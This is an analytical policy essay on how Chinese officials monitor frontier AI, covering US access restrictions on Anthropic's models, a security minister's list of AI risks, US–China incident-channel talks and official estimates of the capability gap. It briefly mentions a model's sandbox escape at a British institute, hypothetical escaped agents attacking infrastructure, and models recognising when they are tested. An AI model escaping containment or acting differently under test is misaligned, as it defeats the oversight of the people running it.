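On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The order was the first American export control aimed at particular AI models. The two models share similar foundations, but Fable 5 was the public version with extra safeguards and Mythos 5 was for trusted partners. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer.

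Officials cited national security and had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. According to a report by the news site Semafor, relayed in Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026), the White House acted partly because it feared that a group with links to China had gained access to Mythos. If the fear was justified, somebody in China may have learned much more about the model than the public record suggests. But links to China can mean many things, and a group of hackers wouldn't necessarily pass what it learned to the people who assess AI risk.

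The US government partly reversed the order two weeks later. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department letter of 26 June let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting the model to vetted partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. Zafar notes that the government had also lifted the restrictions on foreign nationals by 7 July.

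The order probably had little direct effect on Chinese monitoring, because Anthropic's own bans already applied to Chinese users and remained in place afterwards. The indirect effect could have been larger, since the order covered all foreigners, which would include British researchers, and Chinese readers depend on papers by such outside testers. If the order had lasted longer, Chinese officials might have been left with little more than the system cards.

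The US government knew about GPT-5.6 before its full launch, asked for the delay and learned who the first users were. Chinese officials could probably get the same from a Chinese developer if they asked, but there is no public sign that they asked Z.AI.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

The clearest official Chinese statement about foreign models is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. The CAC's journal published it on 13 September 2026, through its account on the messaging app WeChat. Caixin (2026), in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理*, reproduces its opening, in which Chen calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. Chen then lists six risks, which 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints in order:

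| Risk | Chen's main examples |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces that use deepfakes, AI-written rumours and automated accounts |
| Cyberattack and defence | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber; automatic discovery of software flaws |
| Espionage and leaks | Data mining by foreign agencies; Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products; weaknesses in the agent OpenClaw |
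| Unequal technological development | Export controls, blacklists of companies and closed ecosystems |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility and outdated laws |
| Military conflict | AI for intelligence and targeting in the US–Israeli conflict with Iran |

Chen writes that the two American models mark a stage at which AI makes it much easier to find vulnerabilities, develop malicious software and turn both into weapons. In Chen's view, cybersecurity is entering an era of fully automated attack and defence, and some countries and organisations can now carry out complex hacking tasks at low cost, which creates serious risks for China's critical infrastructure. Stan (2026) points out in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen gives no example of an attack, and Martin notes that Chen does not allege that anyone has used either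 model against China.

Published tests of Mythos support Chen's concern, and warning about a capability before anyone has used it is reasonable. But the warning doesn't show that the ministry had any special knowledge, because everything Chen writes about the two models could have come from American announcements and outside tests. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, August 2026) reports that Chinese officials were privately anxious about the model, which they couldn't get, and feared that someone might turn it into an offensive weapon. Their lack of access may have made the anxiety worse, because a defender who can't test a model has to prepare for the worst it might do.

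The six risks on the list don't include loss of control, although TC260 made it a central concern of version 3.0 of the Framework only a day later. Chen doesn't discuss China's own cyber operations either. Most of the list concerns people and governments that use AI against China, as one would expect from an intelligence minister.

China Daily reports that Chen proposes an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, along with more research on AI trends and stronger security reviews. If the ministry got such a platform, the most important choice would be whether to monitor Chinese frontier models too or only foreign ones.

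### Threats abroad and services at home

One reading of this evidence is that the Chinese state watches foreign models as threats and domestic ones as services. Chen's article fits that reading well. By September, GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5 on one hacking benchmark. Z.AI had planned from the start to let anyone download GLM-5.3, so a criminal in China could get it far more easily than Mythos. If Chen had chosen examples only by their danger to Chinese infrastructure, GLM-5.3 would have been a strong candidate, even though Mythos 5 was much better at exploiting flaws.

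Officials may instead worry about both Chinese and foreign models but publish more about the foreign ones. A minister who names an American model offends nobody at home, but naming a Chinese model could hurt a national champion's sales and give Washington an argument for further restrictions. The pattern extends beyond Chen's ministry. CAICT withheld the names of the two Chinese coding models it rated as high-risk, and the police published their inspection findings without naming companies.

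The state's requirements can separate the two readings, since discretion in speeches wouldn't affect them. If regulators privately treated Chinese models as possible cyberweapons, they would have good reason to make developers test for hacking ability. The public filing standard contains no such test. Discretion can't explain that, although officials may informally ask the largest companies for the results of such tests.

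The talks with Alibaba and ByteDance suggest that officials see the best Chinese models not only as services but also as national assets to keep away from foreigners. Some of the state's concern clearly applies to AI of any nationality. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for the system of monitoring, warning and emergency response that TC260 later wrote into the Framework. Xinhua's commentary on the speech connects this with China's own laws and standards, not with American models. State-backed laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing also publish poor results for named Chinese models.

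The first reading is therefore mostly right about routine supervision, and the second explains much of what ministers and ministry institutes say in public. The difference probably comes more from how agencies divide their work than from a belief that Chinese models are harmless. The Ministry of State Security looks for foreign enemies, and the CAC examines services that the public can use. Neither has a clear duty to check whether a Chinese laboratory has just built something dangerous. Requiring Z.AI to send the CAC its ExploitBench results before the next release would be a small change, and it would be good evidence that one of the two agencies had taken on that duty.

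## What China learns through international exchange

Chinese officials and scientists also learn about frontier AI by meeting foreigners at summits and writing reports with them. In September 2026, the Chinese and American governments began formal talks on AI. These exchanges mostly consist of opinion, published research and general advice on methods. There is little public evidence that anyone shares unpublished test results or incident reports, which a government monitoring frontier risk would most want.

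### A network that represents China abroad

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it mainly represents China in international discussions. It also advises the government.

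The association's Chinese name means "research network", which is a better description because it links existing institutions that each keep their own staff and projects. These include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Tsinghua is at the centre, and the network's listed address and telephone number are there. Its best-known experts are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

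A new agency would have needed its own budget and powers, and the government would have had to decide which ministry controlled it. Singer and colleagues argue that a network let the leadership avoid favouring one institute over the others. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

The British and American institutes test models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, with the cooperation of the companies that make them. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. It has no evident power to make them run a particular test or share the results. The British institute can't compel companies to cooperate either, so the main difference is that the two institutes have testers, computers and regular access to developers.

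CnAISDA's position in the Chinese government is unclear. Its leaders say it has official support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible but couldn't establish the exact relationship. A foreign institute that warned the network would therefore not know who would read the warning. It might still reach government bodies, since CAICT could pass it to MIIT and the director of the Shanghai laboratory chairs TC260's AI working group. But this would depend on individuals choosing to share it.

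The membership could also make foreigners cautious. One surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an institute under MIIT that had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or speak for industrial development. It also works with the military industry, including on products that combine civilian and military technology, which an American official would probably consider when deciding whether to share a sensitive cyber test.

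### Joint reports and shared tests

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. China was among the 30 countries represented on the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The report is a review of research, so Chinese officials could learn most of its contents from the published version. Participation gives them a say in the wording and personal contact with specialists they could call later.

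The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that scientists from China, the United States and other countries first drew up in 2025. Its premise is that competitors can all gain from some kinds of safety research, much as rival aircraft makers gain from fewer crashes. The participants mainly share views on which problems matter. The 2026 edition refers to the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework, so Chinese ideas also reach researchers abroad.

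Chinese testers have probably gained more from published foreign work than from either document. The Shanghai laboratory used British software, and CAICT relied on foreign research on deceptive models. Neither had to negotiate an agreement to use this work, but from such sources Chinese testers learn only what foreigners are willing to make public.

Shared tests could provide more information, because two institutes that run the same test on the same model can find out why their results differ. Several governments formed a network of safety institutes in November 2024 and have since run joint tests, but China was not among the ten founding members. In November 2025, a proposal at the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted forum, called for cross-border evaluation and early warning. This would be useful if participants agreed on which tests to run and who receives warnings. A year later,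 the same forum published the report by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which offers expert advice but does not establish a working warning system.

China also wants a permanent institution. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host its headquarters in Shanghai. Much of the proposal was about innovation and helping poorer countries use AI. Such an organisation could collect incident reports from many governments, but it would have to persuade them to send any, most importantly those of the countries with the most advanced models.

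### The US–China talks of 2026

China and the United States held an earlier round of AI talks in 2024, led by diplomats. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, recalled in ChinaTalk's May 2026 conversation *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was at first unreceptive to the idea but agreed after deciding it had little to lose. The Trump administration then dismissed AI safety until Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed them.

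Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Some accounts date the new dialogue to this summit, but it is unclear exactly what he and Xi Jinping set up. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of new channels. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. Neither description covers who would meet or what they would exchange.

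The public record is clearer from September. On the 24th, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping was in Washington at the time, and both governments published the results of the visit. The Chinese text is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version:

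| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | The same, for "SI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, so the two texts differ less than they seem to. Both are very short, and neither defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or promises any test results.

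Trade officials are an odd choice for this work, but Fudan University noted in May that the trade teams were already meeting often and had a stable way to communicate. It also expected the AI talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls. The danger is that negotiators will bargain with safety information. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, and a Chinese negotiator might reasonably have wanted to discuss those restrictions before safety.

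### Did the November meeting take place?

It is unclear whether the AI meeting due by November took place. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the plans included a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents and the sharing of testing methods. A longer version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that Bessent expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be the most useful part of the dialogue for China's monitoring.

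Trump and Xi met on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reprints the Chinese account of the meeting. According to that account, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, energy and farm products. The account doesn't mention a session of the AI dialogue or a working incident channel.

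The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement between the leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This promise about conduct is worth having, but it gives neither side new information about the other's systems. In the same interview, Bessent described American technological leadership as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

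Five days after the summit, the caption to Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. The caption may have been out of date. Officials may also have met privately, or counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. If they held a separate session, what the two sides exchanged is not public.

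### What the incident channel would have to carry

Chinese negotiators apparently knew in September that the hard questions were still open. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, quotes people close to the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short and that they had left the specifics for November. The commentary listed some of these questions, including which events a government must report, how soon, what information it must include, and what happens if it doesn't report. The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.

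These definitions could be surprisingly difficult. Matt Sheehan suggested in the ChinaTalk conversation that Chinese officials worry less than Americans do about foreign terrorists using AI to make weapons. Gewirtz disagreed, describing the Communist Party under Xi as exceptionally preoccupied with worst-case scenarios. If Sheehan is right, an American official might see a model's help with a pathogen as an obvious emergency, while a Chinese counterpart might first ask whether anyone had tried to use it.

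Another problem is that a government can only pass on what it knows. Chinese companies have a few hours to report a serious incident and can usually keep near misses to themselves, so Beijing might learn about an escaped agent too late to warn Washington, or not at all. Kimi K3's sandbox escape happened at a British institute, so a channel between Beijing and Washington might not have carried the news in either direction.

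Bessent suggested that China and the United States warn each other about serious incidents involving their own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This is hard to apply to open-weight models. Suppose someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and runs it on a rented American server, where it starts breaking into hospital computer systems. China knows who trained the model, but the server company knows what the model is doing, and it is hard to say which country should treat the model as its own and give the warning. The same article notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

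The trade officials who run the dialogue for China would need a quick way to reach CNCERT, the CAC and someone who understands frontier models. Military incidents might go through a different channel, since the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### Would either side share what matters?

The main hope for the channel is that it will prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. A simple calculation shows when this might work. Suppose that an AI agent on American servers attacks Chinese power companies, and officials in Beijing think it equally likely that the attack is deliberate or accidental. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that Washington would report an escaped agent after 80% of real accidents, but would tell the same story as a cover in 40% of deliberate attacks. If Washington calls,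 the probability of a deliberate attack falls from 50% to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 33%

which is only mildly reassuring. If the Americans also sent the agent's logs and instructions for stopping it, which they would give away in perhaps 10% of deliberate attacks, the figure would fall to about 11% (assuming that they still sent this material after 80% of accidents). A call is therefore much more valuable if it includes information that is costly to share.

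A missing call would also be evidence. With the original numbers, Washington would fail to call after 20% of accidents and 60% of deliberate attacks, so silence would raise the probability of a deliberate attack to 75%. But Washington might be silent only because the American developer hadn't noticed the escape. If both sides trust the channel too much, it could make a misjudgment more likely.

In the ChinaTalk conversation, Sheehan had very low expectations of a hotline for the two governments to call each other as soon as something goes wrong. He preferred working-level talks between specialists on how to test models for safety risks. American laboratories had done more voluntary testing for frontier risks, while Chinese laboratories were busy complying with their government's rules. Better Chinese tests would also help Americans, because criminals anywhere could use a dangerous Chinese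 model.

Sharing tests is difficult because a good test can help people build the ability it measures. People can use a realistic hacking exercise to train a better hacker, and a detailed biological test may show which steps a novice finds hardest. Sheehan thought the two sides could still share fairly high-level information. They could probably discuss how many attempts to give a model, how to tell whether it recognises a test and when to try retraining its weights, without exchanging the actual tasks. This would improve Chinese monitoring, even if it revealed nothing about an unreleased American model.

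Both governments seem likely to withhold information about unreleased models, serious weaknesses and anything with military value. They are more likely to share information about accidents they both want to stop. The channel could start with a short list of these, such as an agent that spreads across borders or attacks a hospital, and the two sides could practise with an invented case. Even a failed drill would show Beijing gaps in its own response, such as an official who answers the phone but has no number for CNCERT.

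## Official views of the US–China gap before DeepSeek

What Chinese officials want from an exchange with Washington depends partly on how far they think China's best AI models lag behind the best American ones. The size of this gap also matters for monitoring at home. If American models are two years ahead, Chinese officials can read about a dangerous ability in an American system card long before a Chinese model acquires it, but a gap of a few months gives them much less time to prepare.

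Before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, most people in China who spoke about the gap agreed that the United States was ahead, but they disagreed about how large its lead was and how long it would last. Leaders and ministers set targets and made general remarks, while institutes under the ministries supplied statistics. State media tended to reassure readers. Scholars at state universities and academies were often blunter. Company heads with seats in the national parliament or its advisory body spoke partly for their own firms.

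### The targets of 2017

The State Council set the official goals in July 2017, in a national AI plan translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*:

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan |
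| 2030 | World-leading; China is the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan |

The industry targets are fairly easy to check, but the technology targets include no criteria for "in step" or "world-leading". China was also supposed to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025, an early commitment to the kind of testing that CAICT and others now do.

The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading specialists. It also claimed some strengths, including ranking second worldwide in papers and patents and leading in speech and image recognition.

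The next year, Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the standing committee of the national parliament a more detailed account, saying that "the gap is not small". According to Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, China published the most AI papers but ranked 34th in how often they were cited, after adjusting for field. Tan also relayed an Oxford estimate that China's capabilities were about half those of the United States, and warned of a bubble. LinkedIn had counted over 850,000 AI professionals in the United States and just over 50,000 in China, which probably exaggerates the difference because many Chinese engineers don't use LinkedIn.

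### The science minister on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese officials soon had to explain why no Chinese company had built such a chatbot first. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, began cautiously in February 2023, calling ChatGPT "very hot indeed" and raising the ethical problems, as Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post.

On 5 March Wang compared chatbots to football, where everyone dribbles and shoots but it is not easy to be as good as Messi. Wang thought the basic technology was the same everywhere, but that OpenAI had an advantage in getting good answers in real time. This was a reasonable description, since Chinese researchers knew how language models worked but had not built one as good as OpenAI's. Wang did not estimate how long they would need to catch up.

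Press coverage gave quite different impressions of these remarks, and someone who read only the headlines could take the official view as either confident or alarmed. Xinhua's *China to better use AI to serve socio-economic development* (2023) and CCTV+'s *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023) don't mention a gap in their headlines. Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023) put the planning first and then added that China needed to do more work. *ChatGTP Technology Level, Hard to Catch Up" China's Confession*, from the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, called the remarks unprecedented.

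### What a count of models measures

In May 2023 the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which belongs to the science ministry, put numbers on the competition. It counted large models with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. 塔兹鲁特 (2023), in *法媒:人工智能大模型,中国3年发布79个*, a French article that a Chinese news site translated, gives the yearly figures:

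| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11 | 2 |
| 2021 | 30 | 30 |
| 2022 | 37 | 28 |
| January–May 2023 | 18 | 19 |
| Total | 96 | 79 |

China had released 79 of the 175 Chinese and US models, or 45%. Yearly counts are a poor measure of the gap, however. In early 2023, when China's science minister was comparing OpenAI to the footballer Lionel Messi, they would have put China narrowly ahead, after it drew level in 2021 and fell behind again in 2022.

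The count is misleading because it weights every model over the threshold equally. GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, counted the same as a system with two billion. GPT-4 was only one of the 18 American models of early 2023.

Suppose, with invented scores, that one of those 18 models scores 90 on some test and the other 17 score 50, while all 19 Chinese models score 60. The American average is

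(90 + 17 × 50) / 18 ≈ 52

so China is ahead in both the number of models and the average score. But its best model is 30 points behind, and for frontier risk the best model matters most.

A high model count can even be a sign of weakness. Sun Ninghui, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told lawmakers in April 2024 that a model's performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power behind it. *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"* (2024), a blog post about the lecture, includes the Chinese text. If ten times as much computing power adds 10 points to a model's score, a country that gives all its chips to one developer might get one model that scores 80. A country that splits the same chips equally between ten developers would get ten times as many models, but each would score only 70.

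Sun complained that Chinese companies were too divided to combine their strength. *国家信息化发展报告（2023年）* (2024), an official report on China's digital development, described the same situation more positively, presenting the "百模大战" (hundred-model war) mentioned in the August 2024 summary as part of a flourishing industry.

Gao (2023) quotes Zhao Zhiyun, the head of the science ministry's institute, in a Shanghai newspaper as saying that the United States had always had the most models and that China was growing in step with it ("同步增长"). In the English version, *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (Cheng, 2023), Zhao adds that China has to narrow the gap.

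Counts of Chinese models also varied, probably because they used different definitions. In July 2024, a CAICT white paper put the world total at 1,328 models and China's share at 36%, according to China Daily (2024). That makes about 478 Chinese models. Beijing Review (2024) cites another report that found only "more than 100" in March, using a threshold of a billion parameters. 36kr counted 305 in May. A measure that can vary more than fourfold within a few months is not much use for tracking a gap.

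### Companies, papers, patents and computing power

Other official statistics gave China anything from first place to less than half the American total:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies, 2018 | 1,040 | 2,039 |
| Share of the world's AI companies, early 2024 | 15% | 34% |
| Share of the world's computing power, reported in March 2024 | 33% | 34% |
| Generative AI patent applications, 2014–2023 | Over 38,000, the most in the world | |

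The 2018 figures in Tan's lecture come from CAICT and the consultancy Gartner. China Daily's *China home to over one-third of world's AI large language models* (2024) gives the company shares for 2024. By this measure, China went from having about half as many companies as the United States to 44% as many, although the two counts may use different definitions.

Each of these statistics is useful for some purpose. A ministry that wants to create jobs should know how many AI companies there are. But a company might employ five people and have no model of its own, and a patent can protect an idea that nobody uses. Similarly, a count of papers doesn't measure their influence. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (Omaar, 2024), an American assessment, found that China still led in the number of AI papers but that American papers had more influence.

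The near-tie in computing power is particularly easy to misread because CAICT's total includes ordinary computing as well as AI chips. Training a frontier model requires thousands of advanced chips working closely together, so office servers scattered across a country don't help.

CAICT did compare some features of individual models. A table in its *人工智能发展报告(2024 年)* (December 2024) lists how much text each model can handle at once. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and OpenAI's o1 can both handle 128,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). CAICT also wrote that o1 had greatly improved on complex problems in mathematics, physics and programming, which the length of text a model can handle does not measure.

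### Confidence and doubt in 2024

OpenAI's video generator Sora set off another round of worry in February 2024. The annual meetings of parliament and its advisory body followed in March, and China Daily (2024) reported that the government's new emphasis on AI should help allay fears of lagging behind. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Sora would narrow the gap by spurring Chinese companies to copy it. Zhou Hongyi of 360 gave the most specific estimate. He thought China could close the gap in one to two years because products like Sora were basically software.

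State media didn't deny the gap. CGTN (2024), the state's international broadcaster, asked Liu Qingfeng, founder of the AI company iFlytek, how investment could help narrow it. China Daily quoted Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who saw an obvious gap in computing power, cloud servers and AI chips.

Some experts were much gloomier in official meetings. Zeng Yi, the head of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation (not the scientist of the same name who runs Beijing-AISI), told fellow members of China's top advisory body that the gap was "still huge" and might grow. *China's top advisory body told AI gap with US is widening* (South China Morning Post, 2024) reports his remarks and also cites CAICT figures that put the two countries one percentage point apart in computing power.

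Sun's lecture on 26 April was the most thorough assessment. Sun said China was in "跟踪模式" (tracking mode), following the United States, which led in talent, basic algorithms, large models, training data and computing power. Geopolitechs, which translated much of the text, reports that Sun expected this gap to last for a long time. Parliament put the lecture on its website four days later, but Chinese media gave it little coverage, according to The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024).

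The contrast between optimistic newspaper coverage and worried experts has exceptions. In a January 2024 report for Tsinghua University's finance school, Zhu Yashu and Liu Bibo wrote that China had used its own technology platforms to reach a leading position by 2023, a claim hardly anyone in the field would have accepted. According to Global Times, the *World Internet Development Report 2024* said American companies led in top models, while Chinese companies had the advantage in potential and practical uses.

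The disagreement was partly about what "the gap" meant. Zhou was estimating how long it would take to match a known product, while Sun was comparing whole industries, including chipmaking equipment. China could remain dependent on foreign hardware for a decade even if it caught up with Sora in a year.

The speakers also had commercial interests, though that doesn't necessarily make them wrong. Zhou sells AI products, so optimism suited the business. An executive who wants state money has little reason to describe the gap as small. Zeng's company designs chips, and South China Morning Post (2024) reported that Liu told the parliamentary session "we need to acknowledge the gap" while asking for national resources to close it.

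### What the chip controls explained

American restrictions on chip sales supported both the confident and the doubtful view. Officials who wanted to sound confident could present the gap as imposed by the United States rather than as a failure of Chinese science. Zhu Guangyao, a former vice finance minister, accused Washington of erecting barriers to monopolise its lead. But he also wanted Beijing to recognise the gap in computing power, according to South China Morning Post's *economic planning chief focuses on artificial intelligence ahead of key political gathering* (2024).

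The doubters expected the gap to last, partly because of the controls. Sun said the chips China could mass-produce were two to three generations behind the best. Software was another obstacle. Nearly 20,000 people were developing CUDA, the American company Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Sun put that at 20 times the combined staff of all Chinese AI chip companies. Sun warned that if China simply followed the American technical system, these limits would make the gap hard to narrow and might sometimes widen it.

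*Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology* (Li 2025), a review completed in December 2024 by another senior computer scientist at the academy, still lists the shortage of computing power among the field's main concerns.

The controls may also have been a convenient explanation for the gap. Asia Business Daily reported in 2023 that people in the Chinese industry blamed strict censorship as well as the lack of chips. In a lecture to the national parliament, Sun named four dilemmas for Chinese AI: the American lead, the chip bans, weak domestic software and the high cost of applying AI. Censorship was not among them, and it would have been awkward to raise in that setting.

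### How the estimates held up

China missed its target for 2020 as far as large language models were concerned, with two Chinese releases against 11 American ones. But when planners set the target in 2017, few people anywhere expected such models to become the centre of the field.

Later benchmark results are a better test of the statements from 2023 and 2024. Citing Stanford University's AI Index, Bank of China's research institute (2025) reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models fell from 17.5% in 2023 to 0.3% in 2024. The institute applies these figures to several benchmarks, but they probably come from one of them, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Such a test also makes the best models look more alike than they are when they all get most of the questions right.

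Even with these reservations, Wang Zhigang's comparison with Messi was about right for 2023, and Zhou's estimate of one to two years looks accurate. If Sun meant in the lecture that the gap between the best models could not narrow quickly, that was too pessimistic, because it was narrowing that same year. Chips were scarce, but Chinese developers did more with the ones they had than Sun seems to have expected.

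Model counts were the worst measure of the US–China gap. The science ministry's institute found that China and the United States together had over 80% of the world's large models in May 2023, which puts China's share at 36% or slightly more. CAICT's figure for early 2024 was also 36%. The definitions may differ, but an official who followed only these shares would have seen no change while the gap in benchmark scores was closing.

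## Official views of the gap since DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1 on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. R1 scores about 139 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scores 137, and o1, released that December, scores 143. R1 was thus a few months behind the best American models, and Chinese officials no longer had to explain why China had nothing comparable.

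R1 also seemed to show that American chip controls weren't working. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained the model with about a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4. Commentators widely called the release a Sputnik moment for the United States, according to Just Security.

### From R1 to Mythos

The new mood was visible in the Communist Party's newspaper by mid-March 2025, when People's Daily described AI as a paradigm shift that was redefining "the boundaries of human wisdom", as China specialist Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Forum*.

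Xi Jinping was more measured when he addressed the Politburo on 25 April, at its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he claimed a comprehensive leap in China's AI strength, then said in the next sentence that China must "face disparities head-on". Reuters, in a report carried by Business Recorder, translated this as "recognise the gaps". China Daily's English report, *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), opened with "challenges" in chips and software, which sounds milder.

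Xi didn't name the United States or estimate the size of the gap. He listed weaknesses in basic theory, high-end chips and foundational software, and counted data, industries and a huge market among China's strengths. Helen Toner, another contributor to the forum, noticed that the official summary never mentions large language models, although DeepSeek had just made China's models famous. Xi could praise China's progress and admit a gap without contradiction, because the gap was mostly in the theory, chips and software that the models depend on.

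The forum's contributors disagreed about how worried the leadership was. Paul Triolo thought the leadership saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, while Kristy Loke thought it expected to win by getting people and companies to use AI, without racing towards AGI. Triolo's view fits the passage on chips, and Loke's fits the long passages on applications. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that China's leaders had called AI risks "unprecedented" for the first time. Concern about risk therefore rose along with confidence about catching up, perhaps because a country with powerful models has more to worry about.

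Scholars' views were similarly mixed. In October 2025, Di's *China's AI Strategy* urged China to win over third countries with open-source models and low prices. The introduction to the English translation adds that the United States was still ahead in computing power. Di's strategy makes sense for China because its models are good enough to sell and its chips are not.

In February 2026 China Daily reported a finding from the new edition of the International AI Safety Report that Chinese open-weight models had, in some cases, narrowed the gap with leading closed models to less than a year (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). This was a fairly cautious claim for a state newspaper to print, and it came from a report that China had helped to write.

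The following month, the national parliament considered a draft of the new five-year plan. The plan puts AI first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS. The ranking is good evidence of where planners want to spend money but hardly any evidence of what they think about the gap, since AI would probably come first whether China was a month or two years behind.

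In April 2026, Stanford University's latest AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, which Caixin Global reported under the headline *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). But the same month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, none of them Chinese officials. Anyone who had to defend a power grid against the model but couldn't try it would have found little reassurance in the narrow gap.

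The public reaction focused on American restrictions. After Washington ordered Anthropic in June to cut foreigners off from its newest models, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a China Daily opinion article. The private reaction was anxiety about Mythos itself. Stan contrasts this anxiety with a year of Chinese publicity for cheap, open AI. Chen Yixin expressed some of it publicly in a September article on AI risks that named Mythos.

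### Near parity abroad, dependence at home

Since DeepSeek released R1, Chinese officials and state media have mostly told foreigners that China's models compete with America's, while policy texts have focused on what China lacks. Officials rarely quantify how close the two countries are. They prefer to talk about American "anxiety", a word that the commerce ministry, Global Times and the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, all used in the summer and autumn of 2026.

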